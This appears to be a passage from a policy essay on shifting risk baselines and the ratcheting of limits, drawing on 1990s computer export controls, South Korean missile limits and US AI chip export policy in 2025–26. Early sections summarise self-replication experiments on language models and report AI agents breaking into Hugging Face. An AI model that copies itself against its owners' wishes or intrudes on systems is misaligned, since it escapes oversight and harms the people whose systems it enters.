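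It is hard to tell whether people stop noticing capability gains, partly because few studies question the same people repeatedly. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026), which tracked attitudes at Ulster University over three surveys, notes that most earlier research on AI in universities had collected data only once. *From tools to thieves* (2025) gathered 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans, month by month, between May 2023 and August 2024, but could not trace how any one person's view changed. A better test would show the same people the same demonstration every few months, alongside newer ones, and record how their reaction to the old one changed. Researchers often survey experts about when some future ability will arrive, but the answers don't show whether past gains still impress them.

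### The self-replication line

A red line that AI crossed with little reaction would be more direct evidence. The usual example is self-replication. In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. That December, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a paper whose title said AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". The paper received some press coverage but led to no obvious change in policy.

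The researchers had shown something narrower than the title suggests. They gave two downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software for running commands on a computer that held the models' own files, then told each model to replicate itself. Meta's model started a working second copy on the same machine in 50% of trials, and Alibaba's did so in 90%. Neither model had to break into another computer, pay for hardware or hide from anyone trying to stop it. Since people had told the models to make the copy, it is debatable whether they crossed the Beijing line, which allowed replication with human approval and assistance.

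A few months later the UK's AI Security Institute tested the missing steps with a set of tasks called RepliBench (2025). In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions, it did so in only 9 groups. Models could rent cloud computers, but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving rapidly.

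The quiet response to the Fudan paper is therefore weak evidence of a shifting baseline. Some people may have been unconcerned because they were used to such news, but others will have read the paper and correctly judged that the danger had not arrived. The paper could still do harm later. Models have become much stronger since 2025, and if one does spread across the internet against its owner's wishes, officials may remember hearing that AI crossed this line in 2024 and that nothing happened.

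Revisions to official limits are just as hard to interpret. Companies have changed the danger thresholds in their own safety policies, and the EU's threshold is supposed to "reflect the state of the art". A regulator that follows that instruction by always singling out the newest models is moving its baseline on purpose, so the revisions aren't evidence that its staff have forgotten earlier models.

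### After the Hugging Face intrusion

The events of 2026 show that AI could still alarm both the public and the industry. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Letters from employees of AI companies and pauses in training followed, and in September Sanders and Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence. The intrusion may not have caused all of this, since campaigners had called for such a ban the year before.

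The reaction also fits the climate research. Models had been getting gradually better at hacking for years, but a break-in at a well-known company is a yes-or-no event with a date and a victim, more like a flood than a warm winter. People may pay little attention to rising capability and still respond strongly when it produces an incident. This is little reassurance for a ban, because the first serious incident involving a superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond.

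It is too early to know how long the alarm will last. NASA is one example of how a reaction can fade. After Challenger, the agency replaced managers, began tracking every anomaly, and let more engineers join the final pre-launch reviews. The commission that investigated the accident had called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office without that authority, and many safety staff were still funded by the activities they checked. Vaughan reports that other improvements were later undone, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, a piece of foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven died. Foam had come loose on many earlier flights, and a few days after the accident the shuttle programme's manager, who doubted that foam was the cause, said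 "We were comfortable with it."

Seventeen years is not a general rule for how long an accident changes behaviour, and part of the decline had set in well before 2003. Changes at NASA that depended on attention and goodwill were vulnerable once budgets tightened, and the agency never gave safety staff independent funding and authority. The pauses in AI training after July are similarly vulnerable, because a company that announces a voluntary pause can also end it.

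Further incidents could keep people alert or make them complacent. Shuttle engineers grew more confident each time a shuttle flew safely despite a damaged seal. If AI agents break into another dozen companies and do no lasting damage, developers may come to accept intrusions as a normal part of training. An early sign would be a company that records a break-in as expected behaviour and continues a training run it would have stopped in 2026.

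## Ratcheting: why limits are raised, and the case of computer exports in the 1990s

People who have grown used to a danger may not defend a limit on it, but the limit rises only if someone asks for an increase and officials agree. Ratcheting is the repeated raising of a limit under pressure. Identifying it means checking whether the limit has risen several times and hardly ever fallen, and then why it rose. Raising a limit once is a correction if tests show that the products just above it are harmless. A limit is being ratcheted if it keeps rising because sellers, customers or rivals press for it, while the evidence about the danger stays the same. The reasons are the hardest part to judge, because new technology can change the facts and add to the pressure at the same time.

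"Ratcheting" also has nearly opposite uses. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments take on new powers during wars and depressions and later give back only some of them. On his account, a crisis caused by AI would leave restrictions tighter than before. Here the word refers only to limits that loosen.

### Where the pressure comes from

Suppose raising a limit would earn a manufacturer $50 million and cause $300 million of expected harm, spread evenly over 300 million people. The harm is six times the gain, but each person loses only a dollar. The manufacturer can pay lawyers and engineers to argue for the increase, while hardly anyone else has a reason to object. Officials will therefore hear a detailed case for raising the limit and almost nothing against it.

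The manufacturer's best argument is often that foreign rivals already sell the same product, so the limit reduces sales without protecting anyone. This is a good argument when it is true, but officials may depend on the manufacturer for the facts.

Products just below the limit are another argument for raising it. They make the next model up look ordinary, and customers may be able to match that model by combining several permitted ones.

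The agency that decides may also have divided duties that give it a reason to raise the limit. The US Commerce Department, for example, both manages export licences and weighs export promotion against national security, according to GAO's summary *Export Controls* (February 2000).

A raised limit is difficult to lower again because doing so takes away a lawful business and doesn't bring back what companies have already sold. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the US government approved exports of 4,092 high-performance computers to countries such as China and Russia, and lowering the limit later would not have brought them back.

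### From 195 to 190,000

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because foreign governments could use them to design weapons and break codes. It measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces changes in the limit from 1992, when it was 195 MTOPS. For comparison, engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS.

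In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and military buyers there faced a lower limit than civilian buyers until August 2000. The limits in the table from 1996 onward are those for civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the previous limit | Basis for the new figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 | New technology and wider uses |
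| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 | Forecast of which computers would be uncontrollable by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | Eight-processor computer expected in mid-2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | Processors expected within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | Computer of 26,000 MTOPS expected in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | Linked computers expected by the end of 2001 |
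| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 32-processor servers expected in early 2002 |

The limit rose 974-fold over ten years and never fell. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined most of these increases in a series of reports, all titled *Export Controls*.

The 1996 increase drew heavily on a study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University. In it, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart argued that some computers are too hard to control because they are small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through dealers. They expected a computer to become uncontrollable after about two years on the market, when the first owners replace it and the maker loses track of it. They judged that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS had already reached this point and that those of 7,000 MTOPS would by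 1997.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found little evidence for these figures. The study it reviewed put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult at between 200 and several thousand, but never calculated what tracking would cost. It also didn't assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, although that was part of the assignment. Its principal author told GAO that the government didn't have the data. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either, because nobody had asked it to. The Energy Department finished a study of the nuclear risks two and a half years after the increase, and concluded that fast computers would help China's weapons programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests.

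After the 1996 change, the number of computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to work out for themselves whether a buyer in China was civilian or military, sometimes without information that only the government had.

### Limits fitted to the next product

From 1999, officials set the limit just above the speed of computers that manufacturers were about to sell. Intel expected an eight-processor Pentium computer to reach 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000, so the new civilian limit of 12,300 left a margin of 0.4%. The four-processor version was due to reach 6,250, and the military limit became 6,500. This was the reverse of threshold gaming, in which companies design products to fit the government's limits, as Nvidia later did with its chips.

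The Clinton administration told Congress that these computers could run programs for designing advanced aircraft and developing anti-submarine sensors, and that such uses would justify controls if the computers weren't so widely available. GAO reported in *Export Controls* (1999) that it could not check the claim about availability because the administration had never defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The Defense Department said that four- and eight-processor computers would sell in the millions, but an industry study it had used predicted sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 eight-processor machines.

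The next large increase, to 85,000 MTOPS, came ten days before President Clinton left office in January 2001. Officials based it on the speed foreign users could reach by linking many small computers into a cluster. Westin (2001), in *High Performance Computer Export Controls*, testified for GAO that the Defense Department did not expect clusters to reach that speed until the end of the year. Foreign buyers could therefore import computers that fast almost a year before they could assemble them. The new limit also allowed computers that could run all but four of the 194 military applications in a later study by Goodman and his colleagues.

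A year later, the Bush administration raised the limit to 190,000 after a trade group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, asked in a letter for an increase. Industry representatives told defence officials that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would flood the market in early 2002. The administration named ten companies that would make them. GAO checked with all ten for its report *Export Controls* (2002) and found that only Unisys was producing one. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally. Defence officials said that the figure was "driven by the market" and by what the administration thought it could control.

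Faster chips account for only part of the increase in the limit from 12,300 to 190,000 MTOPS. The Pentium behind the 1999 limit was rated at 1,750 MTOPS and the Itanium at 6,500, which is 3.7 times as fast. Officials also went from counting eight processors in a machine to counting 32, a fourfold increase. Together, the two changes multiply the limit by about 15, almost exactly the actual increase. Had officials kept counting eight processors, the faster chip would have raised the limit to only about 46,000.

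Foreign competition explains less of the loosening than supporters of looser limits implied. When the United States relaxed its controls in 1993, Japan, its main rival in supercomputers, protested and kept a stricter limit. American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries, according to GAO's *Export Controls* testimony based on the 1998 report. Japan and Germany had similar export controls.

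Much of the foreign supply was in fact American. In 1999, US companies could ship processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS and the other parts of a multiprocessor computer to civilian buyers in China without a licence. The administration then cited the ease of assembling such computers as a reason to stop controlling finished ones. It called their availability uncontrollable, although it had helped to create that availability by not restricting the parts.

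When the United States made the last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, it acted alone. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinates such controls by consensus, still had a limit of 28,000. The group adopted 190,000 that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) brought the rest of the US rules into line a year later. After the group's change, any government that wanted a lower limit would have had to persuade all the others. In December 2005 the group replaced MTOPS with a new measure of computing speed.

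### The brake that Congress added

Congress made the clearest attempt to stop the ratchet. In November 1997, after a US company had illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the Department of Commerce before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days.

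The wait did not apply to the level at which civilian buyers needed a licence, so President Clinton could raise it from 7,000 to 12,300 with immediate effect in July 1999. The notification level stayed at 2,000 until early the next year, and until then the departments could still look at each computer between 2,000 and 12,300.

These checks stopped some sales. Westin reports that exporters filed 3,764 notifications between February 1998 and September 2000, and that Commerce asked for a licence application in 204 cases. It approved 39 exports with conditions, refused 12, and returned the other 153 applications without approval, some because of concerns about the buyer and others because they were incomplete. Without a national security assessment, GAO couldn't tell how much the 165 unapproved exports would have mattered.

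The duty to justify increases worked less well. The president had to report on foreign supply, on all significant military uses of the newly permitted computers, and on how those uses would affect US security. GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) found that the president's August report covered only 22 of 172 known military uses. In 1999 the White House had also left out the effect on security and written instead about the importance of a strong computer industry. An inadequate report did not stop an increase from taking effect, and the licence limit rose five times in the two and a half years from July 1999.

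Computer companies' supporters in Congress soon attacked the delay. In February 2000, *H. R. 3680* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2000) proposed cutting it to 30 days. In the debate on the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001* (Congressional Record, 2000), Representative Ike Skelton noted that computing power at a given price doubled every 18 months, so a six-month wait took up a third of that time. Zoe Lofgren asked why computers needed a longer review than tanks and missiles, and complained that the rules classed Sony's PlayStation 2 games console as a supercomputer.

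Congress settled on a 60-day wait that October. President Clinton announced the limit of 85,000 on 10 January 2001, and the matching notification level took effect on 20 March. The old wait would have lasted until July. With the two levels equal, the departments also lost their routine review of computers that didn't need a licence. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 law.

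The 1997 law came closest to reversing the trend, since it restored some of the government review that the 1996 change had removed. It made the increases slower and, for a time, safer, but the limit continued to rise.

### Which increases were justified

Some of the increases were clearly right. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, about 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit of 195. If the limit had stayed there, exporters would have needed licences for ordinary office computers, and officials would have had less time to examine the few machines that mattered.

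Clusters are the best argument for the later increases, because a limit far below what buyers can assemble themselves costs sales and gives little protection. By early 2000, people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy, and a research centre in India had one. Experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". GAO itself called the control system ineffective in December 2000, when the limit was 28,000 MTOPS.

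But a cluster was not a full substitute for a single fast computer. Laboratory officials told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software people had to do much of the scheduling by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster was not as capable as a single fast computer. The limit may therefore still have slowed some weapons programmes. Also in 2001, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency judged that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese designers look for gaps in their nuclear programme.

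The case for raising a limit is much weaker when the products it is meant for don't yet exist. If a product arrives late, the higher limit stays in place in the meantime. There was also little commercial urgency in 2002. The Commerce Department had received only 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers at or above the old limit of 85,000, and it had approved 15.

The computer limit therefore shows both ratcheting and reasonable updating. Officials raised it repeatedly and never lowered it, and they did not justify the increases by showing that the computers had become less useful for weapons. Yet technology had made the old limits harder to enforce, which is a legitimate reason to change them. The extent of the harm from the increases is unknown, partly because the Defense Department never completed the security studies that the law required. In 1998, agencies gave GAO no evidence that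 countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers.

### South Korea's missiles

Military rivalry can raise a limit without much help from sellers. South Korea tested its first ballistic missile in 1978. The next year, in return for American technology, it agreed to limit its missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a warhead of 500 kilograms. The United States wanted to avoid an arms race in the region.

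North Korea was not bound by the agreement, and its progress made the limit harder to defend. After North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, the United States and South Korea negotiated a new range of 300 kilometres, which took effect in 2001. They raised it to 800 kilometres in 2012. In 2017, after North Korea's sixth nuclear test, they removed the limit on warhead weight, and in May 2021 Presidents Biden and Moon abolished what remained of the agreement.

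The 2017 change weakened the range limit but left it at 800 kilometres. A missile that can carry two tonnes that far can fly much farther with a lighter warhead, so South Korea could lawfully build missiles capable of exceeding the limit. By 2021, abolishing the limit was a much smaller step than it would have been when the limit was 180 kilometres.

This fits the pattern of ratcheting, since every revision loosened the agreement and none was reversed. But the reasons were better than in the computer case. A stronger North Korea made it more dangerous for South Korea to have only short-range missiles, and the two governments could reasonably decide that this danger now outweighed the risk of an arms race.

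### Protecting a lead and preventing a danger

Export controls largely protect a lead. In 2002, GAO described their security aim as "maintaining a military advantage over potential adversaries". If the fastest American computers run at 100,000 MTOPS and the export limit is 10,000, the United States has a tenfold lead. If its fastest computers later reach 1,000,000, it can raise the limit to 100,000 and keep the same lead. This kind of limit is relative, because where it should be set depends on how far the frontier has advanced. The US government applied similar reasoning when it later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China but held back newer ones.

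Even in export control, this reasoning covers only part of the problem. US policy also aimed to stop the spread of technology for weapons of mass destruction. A computer that helps a country design a warhead remains just as useful for that purpose when American laboratories buy a faster one.

A permanent ban on superintelligence deals almost entirely with this second kind of danger. A system that could escape human control and disempower humanity would still be dangerous even if a stronger one existed elsewhere. The line is absolute because where it should be set depends on what the system can do, not on who is ahead.

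An absolute line can fail quickly if the regulator treats it as relative and raises it as training runs grow. Suppose a superintelligence would take 10^28 operations to train with today's methods, and the law permits training runs of up to 10^26. If the regulator raises the limit tenfold whenever the largest training runs grow tenfold, two increases will bring it to 10^28. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, training the same system will take only about 10^27 operations after two years, so one increase would be enough. To keep the original margin, the regulator would have to cut the limit by two thirds each year.

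The argument from rivals also changes when it is applied to superintelligence. Forbidding American companies to sell a computer achieves little if foreign companies already sell it, but letting American companies build a superintelligence because a foreign company is close to building one adds a second source of danger. Some people would still want to match the rival, because they believe their own country could control such a system and use it for defence. They are treating the line as relative. The main disagreement is whether anyone could control a superintelligence, and the history of computer exports can't settle that.

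Raising a limit can still be right under an absolute ban if the limit is a proxy, such as training compute. Legislators may have set the number low out of caution, and years of testing might show that models well above it can't do what the ban is meant to prevent. Legislators could then raise the compute limit and leave the legal definition of superintelligence unchanged.

In the reports that Congress required in 1997, successive administrations wrote most about foreign supply and least about how the newly permitted computers would affect national security. Under a ban on superintelligence, foreign supply would be no reason to raise the limit, so anyone proposing an increase would need evidence about what the newly permitted systems could do.

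## The loosening of US chip controls from 2025 and its partial reversal

In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nine months later it had allowed the H20 again and was ready to license the H200, which has 6.7 times the H20's total processing performance (TPP). Most of the reasons officials gave for these decisions concerned trade, revenue or competition with Chinese chipmakers, and few concerned how dangerous the chips were.

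### From the H20 to the H200

The first reversal came in July 2025, when, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (2025), the administration quietly assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that selling it would keep Chinese developers attached to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal on magnets made from rare earths, metals whose refining China dominates. None of his reasons made it less likely that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, as the government had feared in April.

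In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the H20 and AMD's MI308 in return for export licences. President Trump said that he had asked for 20% and that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had bargained him down. The payment did not reduce the security risk, because it did not change how well the chips could train models. It was also legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications.

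Nvidia also hoped to sell a chip from its newer Blackwell generation, probably the B30A, which was reportedly half as powerful as its flagship B300. Trump had said in August that he might allow a slowed-down Blackwell, but in November the administration refused, and he said that nobody "other than the United States" would have the most advanced chips.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, the best chip of the older Hopper generation. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes this as an agreement with President Xi Jinping under which the US government would get 25% of sales. The official reason, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), was "to strengthen national security".

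*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) the day before, estimated that a Chinese laboratory could match an American training supercomputer at about 20% extra cost with B30As and about 50% extra with H200s. By those estimates, allowing H200 sales was a smaller concession than the B30A sales Trump had refused, but still a substantial one. As of December 2025, 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented AI chip clusters relied mainly on Hoppers.

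### What the January 2026 rule permits

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the announcement into effect on 15 January. The 2023 limits still determine which chips need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications to export some of these chips to China case by case, where it previously presumed it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

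The exporter must also meet other conditions. One caps the volume sent to China and Macau at 50% of what US customers have received for use in the United States. The rule's introduction applies the cap to the number of chips and the regulation itself applies it to their combined TPP, but for a single model the two limits are equivalent. The count starts with the chip's first commercial shipments in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied American customers with a million H200s since 2024, the cap would let it send up to 500,000 to China, even if Americans had stopped buying them by then.

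A useful side effect of this cap is that a chip designed only for China, as the H20 was, would have a quota of zero under the new policy because it has no US sales. According to the rule's summary, the rule also limits the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so Nvidia can't simply design a new product with a TPP of 20,999 and expect the same treatment.

The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order or take up factory capacity that would have served American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment and confirm the chip's specifications. The buyer must describe its security and the checks it makes on its own customers. Military users are excluded, even as remote customers. If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers may pass a model trained on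 the chips to anyone the exporter hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees.

BIS still presumes refusal for chips sent to China from anywhere other than the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they must first pass through the United States, where the laboratory can test them and the government can collect its money. A separate measure puts a 25% tariff on H200s that enter the United States on their way to China, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An import tariff avoids the constitutional objection to the 15% arrangement but has much the same economic effect.

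### A ceiling fitted to two chips

BIS named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, and the limits match them closely.

| Chip or limit | TPP | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| Main limit of 2023 | 4,800 | No limit |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| MI325X | About 20,920 | 6,000 GB/s |
| Ceiling for case-by-case review, January 2026 | 21,000 | 6,500 GB/s |

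The H200 is 25% below the TPP ceiling, so a ceiling of 16,000 would have been enough for Trump's announcement. The MI325X is only 0.4% below the actual ceiling, the same margin US officials left when they raised the computer export limit in 1999. This time the products were already on the market, so the ceiling did not depend on a manufacturer's forecast.

The new ceiling is about 4.4 times the main 2023 limit. The gap is wider for the H200, because a chip with that much processing power per unit of area needs a licence once its TPP reaches 1,600, and the H200's TPP is almost ten times that.

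The H200 reads its memory only 20% faster than the H20, so a single user generating text would notice little difference, but a developer training a large model gets 6.7 times as much arithmetic from each chip. The 2023 rule had restricted training most, and the government now relaxed that restriction. It also added a limit on memory speed, which the 2022 and 2023 chip limits had lacked, so the controls measured chips better even though they allowed more powerful ones.

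### Nvidia's lobbying and the government's share

China once accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue, according to a Reuters figure cited in PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026).

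Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a Semiconductor Industry Association lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). Teter sits on the trade group's board, and the sum doesn't measure Nvidia's own spending. Sources told CBS News that he spoke to officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

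Huang met Trump in Washington in early December 2025. The final defence bill then left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, and Trump approved H200 sales soon after, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. This sequence suggests that Huang had influence but doesn't prove it, since Trump also had diplomatic reasons to approve the sales.

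There is more detailed evidence on how the government prepared its conditions. A Reuters article in The Straits Times, *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026), reported a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony. The Commerce Department sent Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia asked for comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, which suggested edits. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees BIS, then asked Teter to present the Chinese companies' views to US agencies on a call.

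Regulators routinely consult the companies they regulate, as BIS did before its 2023 rule. They much less often hear, through the seller, from the foreign buyers a security rule is meant to restrain. It isn't clear whether the department accepted any of the edits. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* adds that Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter.

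The government also stood to make money from the sales. Nvidia and AMD applied to ship 3.4 million chips between December and May. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, they would have cost $102 billion, and a 25% tariff would have raised about $25 billion. Actual sales were far smaller. Revenue alone probably doesn't explain the policy, because Trump refused to allow Blackwell sales, which could have raised more. But the tariff gives the government a financial reason to approve the next application, which it didn't have before August 2025.

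### Trade talks and rare earths

China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into electric cars, missiles and fighter aircraft. In April 2025 it began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and foreign carmakers soon ran short. Lutnick's remark about magnets is good evidence that this pressure helped persuade the US to allow H20 sales to China again.

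The link is less direct for the H200. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed a truce in which China suspended a further round of rare-earth restrictions. Six weeks later, Trump presented the H200 decision as settled with Xi. No published agreement makes either the truce or the H200 decision a condition of the other. The administration had also refused to allow B30A sales to China shortly after the South Korea meeting, so China did not get everything it might have wanted.

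A supporter of the H20 decision can argue that it exchanged one security risk for another, because American arms manufacturers need magnets and a shortage might do more immediate harm than a shipment of older chips. But a government that relaxes its controls under such pressure gives its rival a reason to apply the pressure again. The Business Times describes the bills now before Congress, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, as a way to stop a president trading the controls away.

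### Keeping China dependent on American chips

Huang's main strategic argument is that if Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei, its strongest Chinese competitor, which can use the income to improve its own chips and eventually sell them around the world. If they keep buying from Nvidia, he argues, they will go on writing software for Nvidia's chips, and the United States will keep some influence over them. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, he told senators in December 2026 that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

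Kessler made the same argument briefly in January, saying that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The Korea Times reports that Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial research firm, compared the strategy to a drug dealer's, in that Nvidia would get China hooked and the United States would then have power over it.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected this reasoning in January 2026. He argued that China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, and that sales would only give China a big boost during the years this takes. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in restricting their access to chips.

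IFP argued that each H200 exported to China would add to the country's supply of AI chips instead of replacing a Huawei chip, because Chinese buyers wanted far more chips than Huawei could make. It expected China to produce only 1–2% as many AI chips as the United States in 2026, and Huawei did not plan to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. IFP also argued that Beijing could protect Huawei's sales by telling companies to buy from it. It estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 exports would reduce that ratio to less than seven, and in the most extreme scenarios to slightly more than one.

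China's response supports part of each side's case. Its regulators banned imports of the H20 in 2025 and restricted the H200 in 2026, which supports Amodei's view that China would not let itself become dependent. But Beijing would have had less reason to restrict these chips if it thought they posed no threat to Chinese chipmakers, so Huang may be right that American competition would hurt Huawei. His strategy depends on Beijing allowing that competition, which it mostly hasn't done so far.

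### Licences, deliveries and the halt

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally secret licence records. They show that BIS had approved 879,868 chips in 21 applications by 11 May, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested, though BIS may not yet have decided on all the rest. Running at 40% of their top speed, that many H200s could perform about 10^28 operations in a year, enough for about a hundred training runs of 10^26 operations each.

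Almost a third of the approved chips were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review. The department replied that it had followed the January rule, which adds significant security requirements. The rule excludes military users, but it uses BIS's own definition of them rather than the Pentagon's list.

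Tencent and its subsidiaries received approval for 150,000 chips. That is twice the limit of 75,000 per buyer that Reuters had reported in May, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The government may have counted the subsidiaries as separate buyers.

The committee's records don't show how many of the chips reached China. Other evidence suggests that hardly any did in the first half of the year. In May, ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget reports that the companies held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to use Chinese chips. Beijing also reportedly worried that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities because they passed through American territory, a route that allowed the United States to test and tax them.

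Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that limited deliveries were under way in August. By then, China was approving H200 imports case by case, much as the United States was approving exports. Each company had to keep most of its US-licensed allowance outside the mainland.

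Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. If these were all H200s at $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 chips, or 9% of the number BIS had approved by May. Financial Express cites a Reuters report that about another 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Most of those can't have been included in the quarter's sales, since 600,000 chips at that price would cost $18 billion.

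Some of the buyer checks may also have failed. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October despite being on a US export blacklist. Brian Mast, who chairs the House committee, said two companies named in Nvidia's applications were fronts for smuggling. Neither allegation shows how common such cases were.

On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain why, according to *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. BIS had released its rule on remote access to AI chips the day before. Nvidia was also under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has denied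 wrongdoing.

Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him later that month after Trump intervened. He appeared before Congress in early December. Representative Gregory Meeks said Huang acknowledged in a closed session that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, although Huang maintained that the company had not knowingly sold to anyone who would divert them. Senators from both parties criticised him. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, asked why the government had let him put national security at risk. In his written statement to the Senate, Huang did not mention the H200 or say whether shipments would resume.

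### Whether this was a ratchet

The full record of the chip controls moves in both directions.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First limits on AI chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS closes the interconnect gap | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule | Tighter on paper, never enforced |
| April 2025 | H20 needs a licence | Tighter |
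| May 2025 | Government says it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
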